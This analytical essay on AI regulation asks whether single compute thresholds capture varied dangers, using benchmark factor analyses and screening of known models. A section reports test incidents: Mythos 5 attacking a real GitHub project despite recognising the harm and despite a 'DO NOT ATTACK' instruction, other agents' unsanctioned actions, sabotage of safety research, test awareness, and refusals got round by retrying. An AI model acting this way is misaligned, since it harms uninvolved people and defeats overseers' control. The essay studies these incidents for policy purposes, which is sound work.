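American and European laws use compute thresholds, so one number determines who has duties about several different dangers. This is reasonable if the abilities behind those dangers rise together, but if they rise separately, a threshold that is right for biological weapons will be too high or too low for cyber attacks. There is an encouraging precedent in finance, where Yuan and Zhou showed that equal weighting is very hard to beat when one common factor drives all the returns. Most researchers who have looked for a common factor in AI models' scores have found one.

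### One component behind the scores

Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to having many of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To look for the same pattern in AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first component. If the weights are all positive and similar, this component is close to an average score, and researchers usually call it general capability.

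Its share of the total variance depends on how closely the benchmarks are correlated. If there are p benchmarks and each pair has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

The first principal component would account for one twelfth of the variance, or about 8%, if twelve benchmarks were unrelated, and 81% if every pair had a correlation of 0.79. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and found an average correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, very close to the 81% expected if all the correlations were equal.

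Others had found much the same in earlier models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied open models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), and Ren, Basart and colleagues studied chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) presents a larger analysis, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied set of tests.

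| Study | Data | Share of the first component or factor | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80% | 0.45 |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models, 12 benchmarks | 70.8% | 0.54 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 0.50 |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% | 0.45 |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% | 0.71 |

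The last column, the square root of the share left over, shows how far a model's score on a single benchmark typically lies from what its general capability would predict, in standard deviations of that benchmark. If these gaps follow a bell curve, a model of average general capability would be more than one standard deviation from the mean on a given benchmark about 3% of the time by Zhu's figure, but 16% by Epoch AI's. The difference probably has to do with the choice of benchmarks, since Epoch AI included tests of computer use, video and games, while the older studies mostly used written questions.

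To decide whether the remaining variation is noise or reflects further abilities, researchers usually run the same analysis on random numbers. A component counts as real if it is larger than 95% of the corresponding components in random tables of the same size. In Zhu's data, the first component accounted for as much variation as 9.53 benchmarks, against a limit of 1.79 for random data. The second accounted for 0.91, below its limit of 1.57. Epoch AI's second component was borderline, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports up to three components that passed. One earlier study reviewed by Zhu used a looser rule and found eight. The dominance of one component is therefore well supported, but the number of smaller ones depends partly on which rule researchers use.

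### How much a single index misses

Smaller components that fail this test may still be useful. Zhu also tried to predict each model's scores on benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use from its scores on the other benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, although only one had passed the statistical test. This small improvement disappeared when Zhu used decision trees instead of linear methods. Release date and scale alone explained only 46%, so for these tasks a crude average of test scores predicted performance much better than the kind of information used in a compute threshold.

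Ruan and colleagues' results help explain why compute does worse. Within one family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of the variation. But some families got more capability than others from the same compute. Kearns notes that Ruan and colleagues' capability scores gave more accurate predictions than compute or model size did.

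An index can still be a poor guide to particular skills. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, the median correlation between a benchmark and the Epoch Capabilities Index is 0.90, with a reported range of 0.46 to 0.96. At 0.46, the index accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in models' rankings on that benchmark.

Comparing models from different years also inflates these correlations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks that cover both years will be correlated. Regulators have the harder problem of telling this year's models apart. Suppose general capability explains 80% of the variance in test scores across models from many years. Among models released in the same season, the standard deviation of general capability might be only a third as large. General capability would then explain 31% of the variance, because its contribution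 would fall to a ninth while the variance specific to the test stayed the same.

Zhu checked this by removing the release-date trend from every benchmark. The main factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is uncertain, and the true fall could be zero or more than 30 points, but one factor is still dominant in the adjusted figure. A single index therefore seems to separate frontier models from older ones well, but to rank frontier models less well.

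None of these statistics measures danger directly. Zhu's benchmarks test abilities such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and customer service. A model's ability to help with a weapon might follow the same general factor, but nobody can infer that from Zhu's data, which include no test of it.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for each improvement. Benchmark tables would look about the same in both worlds.

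The distinction matters for a law because a contingent correlation can end whenever a developer has different aims. Epoch AI's second component is a hint that this happens. It gives high weights to tasks for agents and negative weights to video, vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence for the contingent view, which seems right because the component barely passed the test against random data.

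Models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text provide a stronger case. Such a model may be useful for designing proteins but unable to answer a question in English, so it would score very low on a general index or, more likely, nobody would test it. The factor analyses cover general-purpose language models, so they leave out the models most likely to break the pattern.

Specialised biology models also need far less compute, so President Biden's executive order 14110, from October 2023, set two reporting thresholds, 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The ten thousand chips that take 116 days to reach 10^26 operations would reach 10^23 in under three hours. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and none of the four AI laws in the United States and Europe has a separate, lower threshold for biology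 models. The 10^23 figure was a judgement, not an estimate from past accidents, so it may well have been too high or too low. But a single threshold would be much worse here, because lowering it to 10^23 for all models would cover a great many ordinary language models in order to catch a few specialised ones.

Persuasion also departs from the general trend. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on tens of thousands of people and found that post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and mattered more than model scale. Such post-training can add very little to a model's total compute, so a company could make a model unusually persuasive while staying well below the compute threshold. New York's act doesn't include persuasion among its catastrophic dangers, but a legislator who wanted to cover it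 would need a trigger other than size.

### Dangers that arrive at different times

OpenAI assigns risk levels by domain. It first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. If both judgements were right, any single cut-off on general capability would have been wrong about one domain for about seven months. It would have imposed cyber safeguards before they were needed if set at the biology date, or left biology uncovered if set at the cyber date.

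Seven months is a fairly short gap, though. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it is about nine points, less than the 13 that separated GPT-4.5 from GPT-5. A legislator could set one early cut-off and accept some unnecessary cyber duties to keep the rule simple. The gap may not even show that the abilities developed unevenly, because OpenAI defines "High" separately for each domain, and a stricter definition in cyber would by itself produce a later date.

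Even a single domain may need dividing. Anthropic separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. A beginner copying a known weapon needs instructions and laboratory technique, whereas a novel weapon would require original research by people who probably have the technique already. A model can be dangerous in the first case long before it is dangerous in the second, so a single "biology score" would hide a distinction that affects which safeguards to demand.

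### What a model can do and what it tends to do

So far the question has been what models are able to do. Harm also depends on propensity, meaning how readily a model does something harmful in a given situation. The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, which targeted real people and organisations, are some unplanned evidence about this. They were very unevenly divided between the models:

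| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol isn't very informative because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online for other agents, and later ones found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent. If the runs had been independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. The lack of misbehavior by the other five models isn't very informative either, since a group that misbehaved in 6.6% of runs would still have a 5% chance of no misbehavior in 44 runs.

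The counts also mix propensity with ability. AISI didn't name the other five models, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports, so they may have been too weak to attempt an attack. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Replaying that incident gives better evidence, because every model starts from the same position. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

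In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI made an attack harder to excuse by adding up to 16 pieces of information to the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work. The additions indicated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The researchers then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

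Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, but this had little effect on what it did. A test of knowledge or reasoning would have measured that recognition but not the behaviour.

Like Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. This is hard to reconcile with the low rates for other models in Anthropic's replays. The two teams used different set-ups and perhaps different models, and their disagreement suggests that nobody can yet give a model a single reliable propensity score. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this was partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

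Tests before release had given little warning. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. That may have been accurate, since Opus 4.8 also attacked in UK AISI's replays, but comparing two models doesn't show how often either will do something dangerous. Different measures of propensity can also give conflicting results for the same model. AISI found that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, never started sabotaging safety research on its own, yet continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

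A legislator who added a safety benchmark to the compute threshold could be counting capability twice. Ren and colleagues calculated a capability score for each chat model and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. One of these, MT-Bench, rates answers by how much people would prefer them, and researchers had used it to measure alignment. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability and 0.80 with training compute, while ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues also note that a more capable model is less likely to cause a random accident but could do more damage if used maliciously.

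### Access and defences

Two models with nearly the same abilities can also pose different risks because of who can use them and what safeguards they have. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive cyber work, and according to iTnews it lacks the safety classifiers built into its generally available sibling, Fable 5. Anthropic treats its tests of Mythos 5's resistance to malicious attacks as applying to Fable 5 as well, so the underlying models are presumably very similar. A criminal could get access to Fable 5 more easily but would face fewer safeguards on Mythos 5. Neither training compute nor a benchmark index would reflect these differences in access and safeguards.

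Access can also change suddenly. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Kumari reports that by the end of the month the government had lifted the restrictions, a limited group of approved American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 had been cleared for wider release. The models' training compute stayed the same throughout, while the number of people who could misuse them fell to almost none and then rose again.

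Whether the same attack does harm depends partly on how careful other people are, which the developer can't control. In AISI's incident, a human maintainer refused the malicious code even after the agent had invented people to argue for it, and a member of the public who suspected another piece of code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

A law could reasonably have lighter rules for models with few users if deliberate misuse were the only concern, since a criminal can't misuse a model without access to it. But models can also cause harm while they are being tested. Mythos 5 was available only by invitation when it attacked the GitHub project, and government evaluators were running it. Anthropic's four earlier incidents also happened in tests, without the cyber safeguards that ship with its released models. An exemption for models with limited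 access would have covered all of these cases.

| What varies | Does training compute track it? | Does a general index track it? | Another crude measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Partly; best within one model family | Yes | – |
| Specialised biological capability | Only with a lower threshold | No | Type of training data |
| Propensity | No sign of it | No sign of it | None that is reliable |
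| Access | No | No | Number of users; whether anyone can download the model |
| Defences | No | No | Whether safeguards are switched on |

### Variety in the break-even formula

Under the break-even formula, a detailed rule needs fewer past cases to match a simple rule when the simple rule is more biased. With a noise variance of 1, a detailed rule with ten parameters needed 225 cases to match a simple rule whose squared bias, b², was 0.04. If differences between the dangers raise b² to 0.36, the detailed rule needs only 25.

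The factor analyses suggest that the break-even point is closer to 25 cases than to 225. Suppose that the true differences in danger between models have the same variance as the noise. The single measure then captures 96% of those differences if b² is 0.04, and 64% if b² is 0.36. At 80%, a typical result for benchmarks, b² is 0.20 and the break-even point is 45 cases. This is little more than an illustration, because danger probably depends less on general capability than benchmark scores do, but the range from 25 to 45 is far below 225.

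However, variety also makes the detailed rule harder to fit. If biology, cyber attack, persuasion and loss of control each need ten separate weights, the rule has 40 parameters, and its break-even point against a single measure with b² of 0.36 goes back up to 108 cases.

There is an option in between, which is to use one blunt measure for each danger. Say that each of four such measures suits its own danger well, so that b² is back to 0.04, and that the rule has four parameters in total. The errors on top of the noise are then:

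| Past cases | One measure for everything | Four blunt measures | Detailed rule with 40 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.84 | Too few cases to fit |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Too few cases to fit |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.361 | 0.044 | 0.040 |

The four blunt measures outperform the single one at ten cases, and the detailed rule doesn't outperform them until 900. That range would stay fairly wide under less convenient assumptions. But there have been no cases of catastrophic harm, so regulators would have to choose four cut-offs by judgement instead of one. Sometimes they know enough to do so, as with biology models, where the reason for a lower threshold is how much compute such models take.

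### Banks differ too

A supporter of the leverage ratio can answer that banks vary too. The big banks of 2006 came from 25 countries, had different businesses, and got into trouble for different reasons, including subprime mortgages and borrowed funds. Yet this one crude ratio separated the banks that failed from those that survived better than most of the alternatives did. On this argument, variety alone does not make a simple rule fail.

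The leverage ratio can cover a bank's many risks because it measures capital, which absorbs every loss. AI has no equivalent measure common to all its risks. For example, a model's poor hacking ability does not make it any safer when someone wants help with a biological virus.

The comparison also shows that a compute threshold measures the wrong thing, because training compute gives some indication of how powerful a model is but none of what would contain the damage. A closer counterpart to the leverage ratio would be a defence that works against many dangers at once, such as limiting a model's internet access during tests. That sort of defence would have helped in AISI's incident whichever of the seven models was running, and nobody would have needed to know in advance which was most inclined to attack.

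Differences among banks mattered too. When the goal was to catch more than 80% of failures, a combination of three ratios gave fewer false alarms than a single ratio. If banks, which keep their accounts in a common form, need a few measures to catch nearly every failure, AI models are unlikely to need fewer.

### Several blunt measures

A small set of measures looks like the best way to handle this variety, but each added measure brings more false alarms. If four independent triggers each flagged 5% of safe models by mistake, a law that covered any model flagged at least once would cover 18.5% of the safe ones. The share is lower when capabilities are correlated, because the same models tend to set off several triggers. If the four scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, it would be about 11%.

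The set should leave out measures that duplicate others. A regulator could borrow Zhu's test for new benchmarks, which is to try to predict their scores from existing ones. If a plain average of the existing scores predicts the new ones well, the new benchmark adds expense but little information. Another mathematics benchmark would probably fail this test, but a question about whether the training data were biological sequences would not, because the answer can't be worked out from general scores. For measures of safe behaviour, Ren and colleagues treat a correlation with capability below 0.40 as low, though they warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

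Three of the possible additions are easy to report. A developer knows what kind of data it trained on, who can use the model and which safeguards are running, and can state each in a line. Access and safeguards can change after release, so the developer has to keep those two entries up to date. They are also better used to decide which duties apply than to decide who is exempt, given what happened with a model that few people could use.

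Propensity is the hardest to include. The available scores depend on how the test is set up, and a model that recognises the test may score better than it should. It seems wiser to assume that any capable agent might go beyond its instructions, and to address that risk in the duties a rule imposes instead of in its trigger. AISI now makes this assumption in its own tests and is building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action while the agent is attempting it.

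## Screening known models: what each kind of rule would have flagged

Economists tested the leverage ratio against bank failures, but nobody can test a compute threshold that way because there is no AI catastrophe on record. The nearest substitute is a judgement by the developer, or by the UK's AISI, that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Comparing a compute threshold with these judgements can at least show whether it picks out the models that worried experts.

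### Twenty-two models

The compute figures come from two Epoch AI lists. The first names 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 10^25 operations to train, and gives compute estimates for 25 of them. The second, a comparison of open and closed models, adds smaller and newer models, along with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 22 models below came out between January 2025 and January 2026 and have both a compute estimate and an index score. Including older models would make the test too easy, since almost any measure would separate 2025 models from 2023 ones.

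Only two of the 22 models count as dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry. Both companies described these decisions as precautions.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Judged dangerous |
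|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0×10^26 | 147.4 | |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 3.8×10^26 | 137.7 | |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5×10^26 | 139.2 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | 143.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0×10^25 | 142.6 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.3×10^25 | 142.0 | |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5×10^25 | 144.9 | |
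| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8×10^24 | 148.2 | |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9×10^24 | 140.8 | |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Alibaba | 4.8×10^24 | 145.8 | |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | Alibaba | 4.8×10^24 | 139.7 | |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 4.4×10^24 | 144.6 | |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 4.4×10^24 | 141.4 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2×10^24 | 146.5 | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2×10^24 | 145.6 | |
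| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 4.1×10^24 | 130.6 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | DeepSeek | 4.0×10^24 | 142.2 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek | 3.5×10^24 | 139.9 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | DeepSeek | 3.3×10^24 | 137.2 | |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 2.3×10^24 | 131.1 | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 2.2×10^24 | 133.1 | |

The models that would matter most are missing. Developers of closed frontier models no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their compute, and no estimates turned up for the closed models of 2026. These five have all prompted a judgement or test result that might make them positives, but the compute column stays empty:

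| Model | Judgement or result | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI: "High" in biology | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI: "High" in cybersecurity | | 155.9 |
| Mythos Preview | AISI: among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen | | |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI: the same | | 158.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI: close to GPT-5.3-Codex on short cyber tasks | | |

### Hits and false alarms

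The first two of the five rules compared here are the compute thresholds in current law. The third flags a model that reaches either 10^26 operations or an index score of 146. The fourth ignores compute and flags any model with an index score of at least 143. The fifth relies on the developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities. The two index cut-offs were chosen with the outcomes already known, as were the cut-offs in the bank studies.

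| Rule | Hits | False alarms | Flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 2 of 2 | 6 of 20 (30%) | Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-Max |
| 10^26 operations | 1 of 2 | 3 of 20 (15%) | Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 |
| 10^26 operations or index of 146 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 20 (25%) | Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Index of 143 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 20 (35%) | Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B (July), Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.7 |
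| Developer's own tests | 2 of 2 | 0 of 20 | None |

The perfect score in the last row is uninformative. Models count as positives because their developers tested them and concluded that they were, so a rule based on the same tests will flag them all. Saunders and Willison's study of British banks had a milder version of this problem, since supervisors both scored the banks' governance and judged which banks were in distress.

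The 10^25 rule's respectable result is based on only two positives. A rule that flagged eight of the 22 models at random would catch both positives 12% of the time. The same method that gave a lower limit of 37% on the true hit rate for three hits out of three gives a lower limit of 22% for two out of two.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI's list of 33 gives training compute figures for another 18 models from 2023 and 2024: Aramco Metabrain, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Doubao-pro, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Grok-2, Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 and Nemotron-4 340B. All 18 fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and none has a comparable danger label. They would add 18 false alarms for the lower threshold and none for the higher one.

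The 10^26 rule misses GPT-5, which has the highest index score of the 22 models, and flags Grok 4, which used the most compute. Transformer notes that Grok 4 was not judged much better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite having more pretraining data than any earlier model. The rule's one correct flag, Claude Opus 4, is uncertain because Epoch AI grades its compute estimate as speculative and thinks the true number was probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. At the lower end of that range, the rule would flag neither of the two positives.

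Compute figures for the same model can differ widely. One Epoch AI list gives 6.4×10^25 operations for GPT-4.5, which is below the American threshold, while the other gives 3.8×10^26, which is about six times as high and above the threshold. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5×10^25 when the true figure was 7.9×10^24, so a regulator using it would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

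These errors damage the screening more than they damage the laws, because a developer can count its own operations. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

### Changing two or three labels

Most of the 20 negatives are labelled negative by default. OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly placed four of them (GPT-4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4) below the level that would have required stronger safeguards. For most of the others, there is no comparable public judgement either way. If a developer never tested for dangerous capabilities, all its models would be labelled negative.

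AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives some reason to doubt the defaults. It reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By June 2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated "High" in cybersecurity.

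GLM-5.2 did less well on AISI's simulated networks. One of them simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Whether GLM-5.2 counts as a positive therefore depends on the test and the threshold.

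Two models in the sample, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, raise the same doubt. They came out eight and six months after Claude Opus 4 and have higher index scores. AISI warns that its cyber results don't carry over to other capabilities, and Opus 4's label is about weapons, so this is a reason to try the change but not evidence that it is correct. Grok 4 also has a higher index score than Opus 4. Anthropic never said that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the line, and counting it as a negative would leave GPT-5 as the only positive.

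| Rule | Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also dangerous | Grok 4 dangerous as well | Only GPT-5 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 2 of 4 hits, 6 of 18 false alarms | 3 of 5, 5 of 17 | 1 of 1, 7 of 21 |
| 10^26 operations | 1 of 4, 3 of 18 | 2 of 5, 2 of 17 | 0 of 1, 4 of 21 |
| 10^26 operations or index of 146 | 4 of 4, 3 of 18 | 5 of 5, 2 of 17 | 1 of 1, 6 of 21 |
| Index of 143 | 4 of 4, 5 of 18 | 5 of 5, 4 of 17 | 1 of 1, 8 of 21 |
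| Developer's own tests | 2 of 4, 0 of 18 | 2 of 5, 0 of 17 | 1 of 1, 1 of 21 |

Changing two labels cuts the 10^25 rule's hit rate from 100% to 50%. The hit rate of the developers' own tests falls by the same amount, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had declared nothing. To catch all four positives by compute alone, a legislator would have to lower the threshold to 4.2×10^24, which would also flag 12 of the 18 harmless models. The rule with two triggers catches all four with only three false alarms. Buckmann and colleagues found the same pattern among banks, where combining measures was worthwhile only when the regulator wanted to catch nearly every failure.

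The comparison is biased towards the index, though. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were candidates for relabelling partly because they scored well on it, so an index trigger was bound to catch them. The exercise does show that the compute rules' results depend heavily on whether small, efficient open models are dangerous. Nobody has published the tests that would settle this for the models in the sample.

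A fixed index cut-off also becomes outdated as small models improve. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, scored 146.2 in March 2026, higher than Claude Opus 4 had scored ten months earlier. Flagging such a cheap model would be right if the index tracked danger, but if it mostly tracks coding and general knowledge, the rule would soon cover a large part of the industry for no good reason.

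All these labels could also be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* summarises polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a closed model with strong cyber skills. Polls of individuals would miss attacks on companies and governments, and three months is a short time, but these polls are one of the few attempts to measure outcomes.

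### Were the developers in the 2026 incidents covered?

American state laws apply their threshold to developers, which corrects some of the misses. GPT-5 was probably below 10^26, but OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if GPT-4.5 was above it. When applied to developers, the 10^26 rule flags OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the nine in the sample. With the original labels, it flags both developers it should and wrongly flags one of the other seven. Duties that apply only to a model above the threshold, such as a report at its release, would still not have covered GPT-5.

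The developers whose models entered outside systems in 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All four had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B. For 10^26 FLOP, there are published estimates only for OpenAI and Anthropic. But Epoch AI tracks the compute use of five leading developers, these four and SpaceXAI, and Google and Meta had very likely at least started a run of that size by 2026. Starting one would be enough under the state laws. Each company's revenue is also far above $500 million.

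So a more accurate trigger would have made little difference to these incidents, because the weakness was in what the companies had to do. California's law was in force throughout, but a developer could publish the framework it required and still give a test machine internet access by mistake.

The developers' incidents happened during testing, and a report due on release day would have come too late for the ones that happened before release. The European rules have a related gap. *Beyond Training* points to exemptions in the AI Act for models that a company deploys only internally.

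Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests in most of the known cases, seems not to have been covered, because a law triggered by training compute doesn't apply to a company that trains no frontier model, however dangerous the models it runs. Lowering the threshold wouldn't change that. The law would have to place a duty on whoever tests a covered model or make the developer responsible for its contractors.

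Coverage matters more for incidents that haven't happened yet. By October 2026, Epoch AI's cyber index put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. AISI points out that once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, monitor its users or stop them from removing its safeguards. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. A run on the simulated networks cost them an estimated $1.19 with that model and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus got further.

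To pass the European threshold of 10^25 with GLM-5.2, Z.ai would have needed about 2.3 times as much compute as it used for GLM-4.7. Reaching the American thresholds of 10^26 would have taken about 23 times as much. The European threshold may therefore cover GLM-5.2, but the American ones probably don't. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models is not yet a substitute, because it examines certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Openness also has benefits for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack.

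### Staying below a compute threshold

The screening assumes that developers chose how much compute to use without considering the law. Once crossing a threshold brings costly duties, some developers may limit their compute to stay below it, much as banks adjusted their behavior in response to risk weights.

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but regulation does not seem to be the reason. Epoch AI points to the gains from post-training and to competitors, who were beating OpenAI at coding and left it little time for a larger run. GPT-5 also came out in August 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53, and it was well above the European threshold anyway.

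A developer can keep a model below a compute threshold by training it on data generated by a larger model. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should include the larger model's. Suppose the larger model took 5×10^26 operations to train and the small one took 5×10^24. The small model's total would be 5.05×10^26 if the larger model's compute counts and 5×10^24 if it doesn't. Counting all of the larger model's compute would close the loophole, but it would also classify every small model trained on a frontier model's output as a frontier model.

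A developer could also split the work. Instead of 10,000 chips performing 10^26 operations together, ten groups of 1,000 chips could each perform 10^25 in the same time. Usually, each group trains a copy of the model on different data, and the groups periodically combine what they have learned. This used to require constant communication, but the groups that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). The paper explains that a developer could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern. It calls dividing a run among cloud providers to escape oversight "compute structuring", and describes the likelihood of anyone trying it as uncertain.

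Splitting a run does not lower its total compute, so a developer who did this to avoid a law that counts every operation would be hiding compute, which is an enforcement problem. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that governments register computing clusters above a certain speed or memory, track chips, examine company accounts and protect whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* adds that regulators could lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. However, lower limits would be more intrusive, and a competent evader might disguise the traffic. The rule was attractive because a developer can apply it by counting, but enforcing it with these measures would be complicated.

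No case has come to light of a developer shrinking or splitting a run to escape a legal threshold. If many did it, models should bunch just below the line, as taxpayers' reported incomes bunch below a tax threshold. The sample has no such cluster: nine of the 22 models lie between 4×10^24 and 5×10^24, less than half the European threshold of 10^25, and none lies between 5.8×10^24 and 1.5×10^25. In the older list, several developers stopped just above the line, including Mistral Large at an estimated 1.1×10^25, though slightly smaller runs would have kept them below it. But most of those runs predate the duties, and estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of two would blur any bunching. Epoch AI also has 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but can't be sure about.

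### Staying below a capability limit

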